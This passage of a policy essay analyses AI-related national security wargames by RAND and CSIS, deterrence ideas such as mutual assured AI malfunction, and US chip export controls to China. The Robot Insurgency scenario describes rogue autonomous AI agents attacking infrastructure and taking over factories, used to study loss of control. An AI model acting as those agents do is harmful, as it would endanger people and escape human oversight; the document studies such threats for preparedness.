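Other governments have tried similar exercises. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues used the same method in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in each session (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026). Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted a day of scenarios in spring 2025 (CIGI, *AI National Security Scenarios*).

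### How beliefs became advice

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, the scenario closest to the race in the previous section. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says its system has passed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for direct government support.

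Participants discussed several ways to help American developers. The government could invest capital, relax energy regulations, or give the companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. Some participants also recommended measures to hold back China's progress, while others recommended an entente, meaning an understanding with Beijing. Their choice among these rested on four judgements:

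1. They had to decide whether to believe the technical claims. China's deadline implied that AGI was within reach, and the American company said outright that it had arrived.
2. They had to decide what AGI meant, because their estimate of the time left to respond depended on the definition.
3. They had to decide whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who saw a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by cutting short its normal procedures. This judgement also affected how seriously participants took options that would help American developers but might destabilise relations with China.
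4. They had to compare the danger of falling behind China with the danger that AI posed to humanity. Those who worried more about China wanted to speed up American work or obstruct Chinese work. Those who worried more about safety would give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding.

The last two judgements correspond to quantities in the game between two countries. A lasting first-mover advantage means a wide gap between A, the value of coming first, and B, the value of coming second. The danger to humanity is a large part of c, the harm from haste. Participants who saw a wide gap and a small danger recommended racing, as the model predicts.

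Participants who recommended an understanding with China fit the model less well. In the model's simplest form, a country that is sure its rival will race should race too, however large c is. The scenario opens with a report that China has already decided to race, yet these participants still wanted to negotiate. They may have thought that Beijing could be talked out of a programme that had barely begun, or that a second hurried programme would add to the danger. Either belief would make their advice reasonable, and the simple model leaves out both.

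The participants disagreed even though they had heard the same briefing. A president in this position could receive two opposite recommendations based on the same intelligence. Better intelligence about China's budget would not resolve the disagreement, so the president would have to decide whose view of the technology to trust.

It is less certain that the beliefs caused the advice. Someone who has favoured a hard line on China for years may, for that reason, find it easier to believe in a lasting first-mover advantage. Participants brought their beliefs with them, so a stronger test would assign groups at random to be told either that the first country's lead would last for decades or that rivals would catch up within months, and then compare their recommendations.

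### When nobody knows who attacked

Robot Insurgency comes a little closer to such a test, because the same people give advice before and after they learn a crucial fact. RAND ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power control systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles and causing disruption across the country. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the committee learns that the attackers are autonomous AI agents. They have spread through digital systems around the world and begun to take over factories. The agents don't communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

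In the first turn, the advice depended on whom the participants suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Response that participants favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI agent | Cooperate with China at once to lock down networks and stop the agent spreading |

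The United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking for its help with a global emergency. Wrongly blaming China would antagonise the country whose cooperation mattered most. If the president blamed a machine when China was responsible, American officials might share details of their network defences with the attacker.

Participants looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Uncertainty about further attacks led them to favour more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive steps.

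After learning that AI agents were responsible, participants in all four runs said that international cooperation, including with China, was vital. This is better evidence that beliefs shape advice than Two Moonshots provides, because the same people were responding to new facts. It doesn't show that a president should wait for proof before responding, because RAND's researchers had decided in advance that the culprit would be a rogue AI so that they could study the loss of control over AI. If the second turn had confirmed Chinese responsibility, a week of patience might have looked like a serious mistake.

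Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held separate mock Principals Committee meetings on cyberattacks, in a study republished by The Republic of Agora (2025). The attacker was Russia, China or Iran, and the level of destruction differed each time. The researchers expected participants to struggle to define a "proportional" response. This is even harder when the attacker has no territory, government or known aims. RAND's participants considered counterattacks ranging from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far.

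In two of the runs, participants also disagreed about whether civilians should help, perhaps by destroying machines that could become dangerous. Opponents replied that vigilantes might wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery. Neither run ended in agreement, but participants in both wanted a plan for what to tell the public.

### A rival with a lead in cyber AI

In Cyber Surprise, which RAND ran six times, China leads the United States in AI for cyber operations. In the race experiment described earlier, players who had fallen behind tended to make unsafe moves. A government that expects a rival's lead to keep growing may also consider a preventive attack, meaning one intended to stop the rival from becoming stronger.

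Advisers considering such a step need some idea of how Beijing would respond. Participants can't find out in RAND's format because it has only two turns and no Chinese team. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise with a different design, which CSIS ran on 21 July 2026. Members of two House of Representatives committees, from both parties, played Washington in a scenario that began in summer 2027. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing.

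An opponent that responds is better than a scripted one, and serving politicians know more than analysts about what voters will accept. But the agent learned from operations that China carried out without a decisive lead in AI, so its behaviour may be a poor guide to what Chinese leaders would do if they had one.

### A pandemic that began with an AI model

The scenario with the most participants is Viral Uplift. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior government officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. Specialists use "uplift" to mean the help AI gives someone trying to make a weapon. In the scenario, a virus generated with AI escapes by accident and causes a global pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

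Participants' advice again depended on a judgement about the technology, in this case whether AI is a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats. If AI mainly helps people who could already make such weapons, a government can concentrate on known laboratories and groups. If it brings the weapons within reach of many new people, watching those laboratories and groups will miss most of them, and the case for restricting the AI models is stronger. Participants disagreed about which approach was more useful. They also had to consider the thresholds for deterrence and escalation, and how much scientific and commercial progress to sacrifice for security.

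They ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability. It would help against a natural outbreak, an accident or an attack, so a government can pay for it without first settling the argument about AI models. Participants in Robot Insurgency similarly favoured some measures regardless of who the attacker was. Advisers may agree to fund measures like these even when they disagree about what caused the crisis.

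ThinkTankWeekly's *Infinite Potential* (2026), a short summary of the RAND report, says the exercises showed that containing advanced AI capabilities is probably infeasible, and that participants preferred to build resilience through medical countermeasures, partnerships with companies and threat detection. Their preference is informative, but the exercises are weak evidence that containment would fail, because the scenario begins after the virus has escaped and while several groups are already seeking similar weapons. People who start from that point will naturally spend their two hours on coping with the damage. A scenario that began a year earlier, with one dangerous model still under its developer's control, might have produced different priorities.

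### What the advisers lacked

Participants in Two Moonshots wanted a quick way to check technical claims and to judge whether a particular breakthrough would give its owner a lasting advantage. The claims made when GPT-6 Astra appeared show that the problem is realistic. Checking takes time even when a company consents. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, and an inquiry that long would take up about a fifth of the Chinese programme's 12-month schedule.

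The government would probably need the companies' help with the checking. Participants in Robot Insurgency wanted to analyse unfamiliar AI models rapidly, trace their origin, and establish whether an attack was deliberate or accidental. Many pointed out that most of the people who could do this were in the private sector. The government would also need information from the owners of the affected networks. In Two Moonshots, the firm that best understands the supposed AGI is also asking for public support. Its participants wanted the government to develop a framework for dealing with AI companies as the technology became more powerful.

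In every run of Robot Insurgency, participants also questioned whether the United States could shut down large numbers of robots, vehicles and industrial control systems. They didn't know which were most vulnerable, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. A shutdown would need the cooperation of the companies that make and operate the machines, some of them abroad. Some participants suggested building physical switches into the machines, because a compromised machine might not respond to a remote command. In two runs, others raised concerns about security and civil rights. Participants also asked for estimates of the economic and social harm their emergency measures would do.

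Some of the measures participants wanted have to be in place before a crisis. All four groups said that a back channel to Beijing for discussing rogue AI would be useful, and that officials should set it up in advance so that both sides were familiar with the threat. One group noticed that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks that any response would use, and asked for secure communications that didn't depend on them. Participants in every run wanted backups for essential services such as finance, food supply and health care.

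These lists should be treated with some scepticism. RAND's notetakers were listening for missing capabilities and plans, including ones the discussion only implied, so they were bound to report many. The participants also had no budget, so they could ask for a shutdown system, a back channel and a second communications network without choosing between them. It is more convincing that people with long experience of government indicated that the United States had no adequate plan for finding and disabling compromised machines. A secret plan might exist, but it would be of little use in the first week of a crisis if the officials who had to use it didn't know about it.

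### From simulated advice to a real president

Presidents don't always do what their advisers recommend. In October 1962 the Joint Chiefs of Staff urged President Kennedy to bomb the Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and he chose a naval blockade instead. Presidents also answer to voters, donors and Congress. RAND's participants didn't have to win an election and could set such pressures aside.

The participants also didn't have to face the consequences of their decisions. An official who recommends a confrontation over Taiwan in an exercise goes home two hours later, and nobody has died. This might make people bolder than they would be in office, but it might also make them calmer, since they aren't exhausted, frightened or worried about blame. We can't tell from the exercises which effect is larger.

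The format also gives participants little chance to postpone a difficult decision, as presidents often do, because a two-hour meeting about an acute emergency has to produce a recommendation. A real government that heard of a Chinese programme might ask for another intelligence assessment, argue about it for a month and then approve part of a budget request. RAND chose emergencies because it wanted to study them, so the number of times it runs a scenario is not evidence of how likely that scenario is.

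RAND's centre paid for the exercises partly with gifts from supporters such as Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have long funded research on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations. But the choice of crises affects what participants worry about, and a centre with different interests might have staged a stock market crash or a wave of unemployment. Girven does mention economic disruption among the nine scenarios.

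The small number of meetings also limits the findings. Smith and colleagues mostly report how many groups raised a point, without saying how many people in each group agreed with it. An idea that comes up in only half of all such meetings would still come up in four out of four about one time in 16. The team also made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action as it went along, so the runs weren't exact repetitions. Viral Uplift, with its ten exercises, provides stronger evidence, but its participants weren't a random sample of the people who advise presidents.

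The exercises are better evidence of what advisers might argue than of what a president would decide. They show that experienced people can hear the same facts about AGI and give opposite advice, and they identify the beliefs that lead to the disagreement. A real president's advisers may well disagree for the same reasons. RAND doesn't claim to know how often each side would win or what the president would then do. Girven says the aim is preparedness, not prediction, and Smith and colleagues describe their report as an initial view.

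Smith and colleagues propose rerunning Robot Insurgency with participants who can trace the attack quickly, or who have finished playbooks to criticise. If those groups agreed on a response sooner than groups without such help, the government would have a reason to pay for that help.

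## Attack, deterrence or resilience when a rival may reach AGI first

Participants in the simulated meetings disagreed about whether the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead. Suppose a president concludes that the lead would last and that the rival will get there first. Even if the rival sincerely promised not to exploit its position, nobody could hold it to that promise once it had become much stronger, because states have no court or police force above them. The rival's next leader might also see no reason to keep the promise.

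### Why a sincere promise may not prevent an attack

War destroys things that both sides could have kept, so there should usually be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that states sometimes fail to reach one partly because of the commitment problem, in which both sides know in advance that one of them will later have a reason to break the settlement. A country that expects to become weaker may then launch a preventive attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

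Suppose two countries are dividing benefits worth 100, of which 20 arrive before the rival reaches AGI and 80 afterwards. A war today would settle the division permanently. Each side has an even chance of winning and would lose 10 in the fighting, so each expects 40. An even split without war would give each 50.

The even split won't last if AGI cuts the weaker country's chance of winning a later war to 10 per cent. That country would then lose more by fighting over the remaining 80 than it could expect to gain, so the rival could keep all of it. The most the rival can reliably hand over is the 20 available today. The weaker country expects 40 from attacking now, so it attacks, even if it has misjudged nothing and neither side wants conquest.

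The result depends on the size of the shift and the cost of war. If AGI cut the weaker country's chance only to 40 per cent, it could expect 22 from a later war, and a payment of 19 today would persuade it to wait. If war cost each side 50 instead of 10, the weaker country would gain nothing by attacking today.

### How far AGI would shift power between nuclear states

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) assesses the dangers of the race in five essays for RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In one essay, Fearon argues that AGI would shift power between nuclear states much less than people assume.

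Nuclear weapons allow a weak state to destroy a strong one's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. To change this, AGI would have to let its owner either destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in one strike or block every one that the enemy launched. Fearon thinks neither is likely. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could test, against an opponent that could hide its weapons, build decoys and make some choices at random. He doubts that AGI could even reliably estimate the odds of success. His main exception is a machine that could control the minds of enemy leaders and officers. He isn't sure what could be done about that, but he thinks nuclear weapons might then be one of the lesser problems.

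If Fearon is right, both numbers in the example change in favour of peace, because war today would be ruinous and the country without AGI would keep enough power to refuse demands on the matters it cares about most. But nuclear weapons don't stop a rival from becoming far richer. Fearon also accepts that AGI could help a state seize less vital territory or defeat a country without nuclear weapons, and that better targeting could help China early in an attack on Taiwan.

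Leaders may also act on a false belief. Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to the Kreps and colleagues volume, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers expect of AGI, regardless of what it can do. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, points out in his essay that Cold War governments had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction, whereas the balance in AI could change within weeks or months.

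The threat of nuclear retaliation is also least convincing against small attacks. A president might believe that bombing a rival's data centres would lead to nuclear war, but not that secretly sabotaging a piece of its software would.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the motive for preventive attack can be a source of stability. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, in which each state threatens to disable any rival project that aims at sole control of superintelligence. If every state expects this response, none makes the attempt.

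They give two reasons to expect a state to carry out the threat. A rival that lost control of its superintelligence would put everybody in danger, and one that kept control could dominate everybody else. The threat doesn't cover ordinary AI development. They combine it with continued competition and efforts to keep advanced chips and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists.

The threatened measures escalate in steps. A state begins with espionage to learn what the rival is building. It can then move to covert sabotage that degrades the project, to open cyberattacks, and to physical attacks on data centres, though Hendrycks and his co-authors think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. Beyond that, it can threaten targets unrelated to AI. The milder measures are important because they let a worried government act without starting a war.

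The threat can deter a rival only under demanding conditions. The worried government must detect the bid in time and be able to delay it substantially. The rival must believe that this government would act despite the risk of retaliation. It must also believe that its project will be safe from attack if it stays within the limits, because otherwise it gains nothing by holding back.

### Objections to the threat

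Much of the criticism comes from RAND. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) examined the proposal soon after it appeared. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* later developed the criticism and offered an alternative.

Mazarr objects that nobody could say when to attack. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, quickly in some fields and slowly in others, with no moment at which one country clearly gets far ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues point to a more specific danger sign, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and so improve very quickly. That is a better red line than superintelligence itself, but it is still blurred, because AI already helps with AI research and no obvious point separates extensive help from full automation. Mueller notes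 that announcing an exact line would also let a rival know how close it can safely go.

Even with a clear line, governments might not know when a rival had crossed it. Mazarr doubts that intelligence on another country's AI progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on espionage, and Brundage's essay gives them some support by reporting that leading AI companies are years away from reliably keeping out skilled government hackers and that the largest computing projects are hard to hide. But a government that can spy on a rival's laboratory may also be able to steal the model. It would then have less reason to destroy the project, and the project's owner would have less of a monopoly to protect.

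A third difficulty is the number of targets. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. But MAIM threatens only the project making the bid, which could be sabotaged through software as well as by force. The threat should therefore be most effective while a leading project depends on a few enormous sites. It would weaken if developers learned to spread training more widely, which Katzke and Futerman think possible.

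Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. During the Cold War, neither superpower could gain by striking first, because the other could still strike back. Under MAIM, both sides prepare to strike first and watch each other for a reason to do so. Mazarr and his colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The threat might also encourage a country to race in secret to build superintelligence, since it might be able to block the attack if it succeeded in time.

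Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they are describing deterrence, not advocating attacks. They argue that sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already exists, so governments should make it safer, for instance by explaining the escalation ladder to one another and building data centres far from cities. This is partly persuasive. The motive for a preventive attack would exist even if nobody had named it, and an attack on a remote site would kill fewer people. But remote sites also make an attack easier to contemplate, so it is hard for a government to both limit the damage from an attack and discourage one. Mueller mentions the opposite measure, placing likely targets near civilians so that an attacker fears escalation.

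Secrecy adds to the danger of escalation. Mueller argues that threats of retaliation do little to deter a government that expects nobody to trace its sabotage. Fearon observes that armed forces under constant cyberattack can't be sure whether a failure is the enemy's doing or their own, and an AI company whose training run goes wrong could be in the same position. A government already looking for sabotage might retaliate for an accident.

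### Sabotage as the expected result

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, gives a theoretical reason to doubt that sabotage would remain only a threat. In the basic race model of Abraham and colleagues, two countries choose only how fast to develop AGI. In Root's model, the United States and China can also damage each other's progress. When each chooses only once, both would do best economically if both cooperated, but in equilibrium they sabotage each other.

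The following payoffs, which are invented for illustration, have the same structure. Each entry is one country's payoff.

| | Rival does not sabotage | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| Country does not sabotage | 10 | 3 |
| Country sabotages | 12 | 5 |

Sabotage is the better choice whatever the rival does, so each country ends up with 5 when it could have had 10. This assumes that a country gains more than it loses by hurting its rival, that neither can enforce a promise, and that neither suffers later for its choice. The last assumption is doubtful. If exposure and retaliation would lower a lone saboteur's payoff by more than 2, a country does better to leave a peaceful rival alone. Being able to trace attacks could therefore change the outcome even if it did nothing to prevent the damage.

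Root then adds destabilising "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes the competition worse. The result for repeated play is surprising, because the prospect of retaliation usually helps sustain restraint. This may be because a country about to make a decisive breakthrough has little to fear from later rounds, which also undermines restraint in the repeated version of the basic race model. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI, its spread to other groups, or AI that doesn't do what its makers intend.

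This is a problem for MAIM because deterrence works only if holding back keeps a country's projects safe. In Root's basic game, a rival would sabotage them anyway. The likely result is continual low-level conflict, with each side treating the other's attacks as proof that it needs to hurry.

### Making a rival's lead survivable

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to prepare for AGI whoever builds it first. They want to make the American AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons evolve. The strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and leave future leaders as many options as possible, not to win the race or slow it down. It draws on the measures that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry, when a country that could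 ride out an attack did not need to launch its own missiles at the first warning.

In the earlier example, a country attacked because AGI would cut its chance of winning a later war from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. If better defences kept that chance at 40 per cent, a modest concession would be enough to keep the peace. Resilience thus reduces the commitment problem without either country having to trust a promise.

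Critics and supporters of this general approach have suggested a long list of things to protect:

- **The AI industry.** Mueller's essay discusses ways to conceal, harden and duplicate laboratories, chip factories, data centres and power supplies, and to rebuild them after an attack. Researchers and the models themselves also need protection.
- **The armed forces.** Fearon recommends isolating nuclear command systems from outside networks much more rigorously, and keeping submarines, aircraft and mobile launchers hard to find. He would protect conventional missiles in the western Pacific in the same way.
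- **Civilian life.** Mazarr includes infrastructure, cybersecurity, disaster recovery, public training, and practice at running essential services when some systems have failed.

Most of the cost of resilience comes at the start, whether or not an attack ever happens. Mueller notes that duplicate facilities and tight security also make AI development less efficient, which leaders will mind more if they think coming first is very valuable. Partial protection may achieve little, because an attacker can choose the weakest point. Private companies own most of the American industry and may refuse to bear these costs for a danger they don't believe in. Threatening retaliation looks cheap by comparison, since the United States already pays for the forces that would carry it out. But most resilience measures don't threaten anybody, and many would also help against terrorists and accidents.

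Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, combines this kind of protection with better intelligence, enough AI investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and formal pledges not to attack the other side's AI projects. The pledges face the commitment problem again, which he partly acknowledges when he says promises alone would not be strong enough. The investment may prolong the race if both governments insist on not falling behind.

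Resilience, the strategy of surviving a rival's lead, would fail if that lead grew faster than the defences. Several of the RAND writers expect a delay between invention and use, because factories, testing and military training take time. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their essay for Kreps and colleagues, expect the gap between the leading powers to be too short to exploit. But if AGI could rapidly improve itself and speed up production, a defence against this year's weapons might be useless against next year's. Resilience would also fall short if the main danger were an uncontrollable AI, which could threaten everyone, including its owner. And it would do little about slow decline. A country might remain impossible to invade while a much richer rival set the terms of trade, bought off its allies and supplied the technology it depended on.

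### Making rivals easier to understand

A government might have less reason to attack or threaten a rival if it could see what that rival was doing. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long, ambiguous approach to AGI, when each side may misread the other's abilities and intentions. She therefore favours faster development with enough openness for governments to follow one another's progress. AGI might then help rivals in a crisis by giving them similar forecasts of each move's consequences.

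Her argument depends on more openness than a country with a temporary lead may want, as she recognises. Speed shortens the time in which a rival could attack, but she doesn't weigh the fact that it also makes the shift in power more abrupt, and promises are least credible when power shifts abruptly. She also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which leaves a long period of ambiguity to shorten. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. On his forecast, that period is much shorter, and there is much less time for safety work.

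Brundage sees speed as a danger in itself. He points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies allowing them to relax their safeguards if competitors did so. He proposes common standards for human oversight, security and access to weapons-related knowledge, together with inspections and rewards for compliance. In extreme cases, a coalition could threaten force against a state that broke the rules. The red line would be clearer than MAIM's because the states would have agreed on it beforehand, but reaching that agreement might take years.

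Vaynman and Volpe are more doubtful about inspections. Factories and armies can use the same AI, so checking how it is used could expose both commercial and military secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military AI to carry technical markers or use distinct hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to markets. The markers could help an officer tell a military drone from a civilian one, but they would do little to help a president learn what a laboratory was training.

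### What would settle the choice

Of the three options, a preventive attack requires the most confidence. The leader must believe that the rival's advantage would last, that it would threaten the country's survival, that an attack would cause a long delay, and that the retaliation would be bearable. If each belief independently had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be 41 per cent. The leader would also need a plan for using the delay, because the rival would keep most of its knowledge and have a new reason for hostility.

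MAIM requires less certainty about how AGI would change a war, but much better knowledge of the rival's unreleased models and of how the rival would interpret a warning. A government can start building resilience without either. To decide how much to spend on it, the government mainly needs to know which weaknesses an attacker could exploit and how long repairs and new defences would take. It can learn much of this by testing its own systems.

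The rival's plans also matter. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then copy what it could and try to put the technology to better use. If so, Beijing would want to spy on American laboratories but have little reason to destroy them. Mazarr finds that neither government yet behaves as if it expects a sudden, permanent defeat. That could change if either came to believe that AGI would bring overwhelming military power, so Mueller advises Washington not to exaggerate what AGI could do. He concedes that the government has less influence over such beliefs than companies trying to attract investors do.

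## American sales of advanced AI chips to China

A government can try to slow a rival without attacking it by refusing to sell it the hardware it needs. In AI, that hardware is mainly Nvidia chips, which developers in both the United States and China use to train large models. Between October 2022 and November 2026, two American presidents repeatedly had to decide whether Chinese companies could buy these chips, and Donald Trump changed his policy more than once.

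Most of these decisions were rules and licences from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls sensitive exports. The president can overrule BIS, other departments can lobby it, and Congress can question its officials or change the law.

### The controls up to early 2025

President Biden's administration issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said they were meant to limit China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips critical for military advantage. Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips that it could still sell to China, and a year later BIS changed the technical limits to cover them. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* notes that the revision kept the strict China-wide licence requirement and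 that the press expected updates at least once a year. Nvidia responded with another chip, the H20, which stayed within the new limits.

In December 2024 BIS published a rule in the Federal Register that extended the controls to some high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. BIS also added 140 organisations to its Entity List (Kelley Drye, *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*, 2024). American companies need a licence to supply anyone on that list, and BIS usually refuses to grant one.

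Biden's last major step, in January 2025, was the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes it as a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. But Cleary's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes repeated tightening of controls on China from Biden's final weeks into the start of Trump's second term.

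### The H20 and the government's share

In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of the H20, telling Nvidia that the chips might end up in Chinese supercomputers. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market eventually fell from a high of 95 per cent to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn’t sold a single H200 to China*. Huang called the loss of the market a mistake and lobbied for a reversal.

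He got one in July, shortly after meeting Trump. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and said he had first asked for 20. He dismissed the security objection by calling the chip obsolete. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the reversal was part of a deal over Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets, and that selling China weaker chips would keep its developers hooked on American technology.

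The payment's legal basis was doubtful because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a rule requiring the payment.

### The H200

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, but not its newer Blackwell chips. This time the government would take 25 per cent. He said the sales would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers.

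BIS set out the conditions in January 2026. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, exporters must screen buyers, and China can receive no more than half the volume that American customers buy. The testing requirement brings the chips through the United States on their way from factories in Taiwan to China, so the government can collect its 25 per cent as an import tariff.

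The White House adviser David Sacks led the argument for selling the chips, while members of Congress and former officials from both parties attacked the decision, according to The Indian Express' *China has not yet received any Nvidia H200 chips, US official says*. Nvidia also had influence. KPBS's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026) reports that House members later questioned Huang about Nvidia's $25 million donation to Trump's White House ballroom, which Nvidia made a month before the H200 decision. Huang said the donation and the decision were unrelated. He also testified that the White House had asked for the donation, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). The timing is awkward but proves little, since Huang had argued for sales to China long before the donation.

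There is better evidence that Nvidia helped shape the conditions. According to *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), by the Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, sent Teter the proposed security conditions around early 2026. Teter passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps other Chinese companies, which suggested edits. At Kessler's request, Teter then presented the companies' position on a call between US government agencies. This account comes from critics of the sales. Regulators often ask buyers whether they can comply with a rule, but these buyers were commenting on safeguards against their own country's government and army.

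### Beijing decides whether to buy

Permission from the American government did not guarantee a sale, because the Chinese government also had to let its companies buy. It wanted them to use domestic chips, so that Chinese chipmakers would have customers and no foreign government could cut off the supply. But it also wanted its AI developers to compete with American ones, which is easier with better hardware.

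Beijing had already discouraged purchases of the H20 in 2025, when regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws. Tom's Hardware reports that after the H200 announcement, Beijing called China's largest technology companies to an emergency meeting to ask how many H200s they wanted. A month later it told them to pause purchases. It then allowed purchases only in "special circumstances", which seemed to mean for university research laboratories.

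In February 2026 a Commerce Department official said that as far as he knew, no H200s had been sold to China. By May the department had cleared around ten Chinese firms to buy them, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but none had received a delivery. On 14 July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* and Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

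The American licensing process was enough to explain the lack of sales in February, but not by May, at least for the approved firms. Beijing's reluctance or disagreement over the conditions had probably become more important by then. Trump had taken political criticism for allowing the sales, but Nvidia and the Treasury had received very little money from them.

### The tightening before the Shenzhen meeting

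Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting them in data centres abroad. The Diffusion Rule would have restricted this, but the administration had neither enforced nor replaced it. In July Kessler told Congress that the rule wasn't worth replacing, though he promised further action on chips and AI. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) says the delay allowed billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips to reach data centres that Chinese AI companies used.

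A scandal made the delay harder to defend. On 12 November Huang resigned after reports of affairs, including one with a former executive of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. US officials suspect the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, and the Commerce and Justice Departments had been investigating whether Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips to China. Huang says he did not believe she was a spy, and Nvidia and Megaspeed deny wrongdoing.

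The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already challenged Lutnick over the issue in the White House Situation Room, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), which relays reporting by CNN. Bessent then said publicly that four agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist and that Commerce had not.

On 16 November, as Trump left for Asia to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, BIS issued a new rule. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equal to about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Most shipments of advanced chips to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, also need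 a licence. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that if a data centre refuses to identify its customers, BIS will presume that the exporter knew about Chinese use above the limit.

The limit applies to one data centre or to several that operate as a single system, so a Chinese company might stay within it by renting 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites. That would work for many small jobs but would be awkward for training one large model, which requires chips that exchange data constantly. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. Inspectors may find that exemption difficult to police, because chips that recommend videos during the day can train a model at night.

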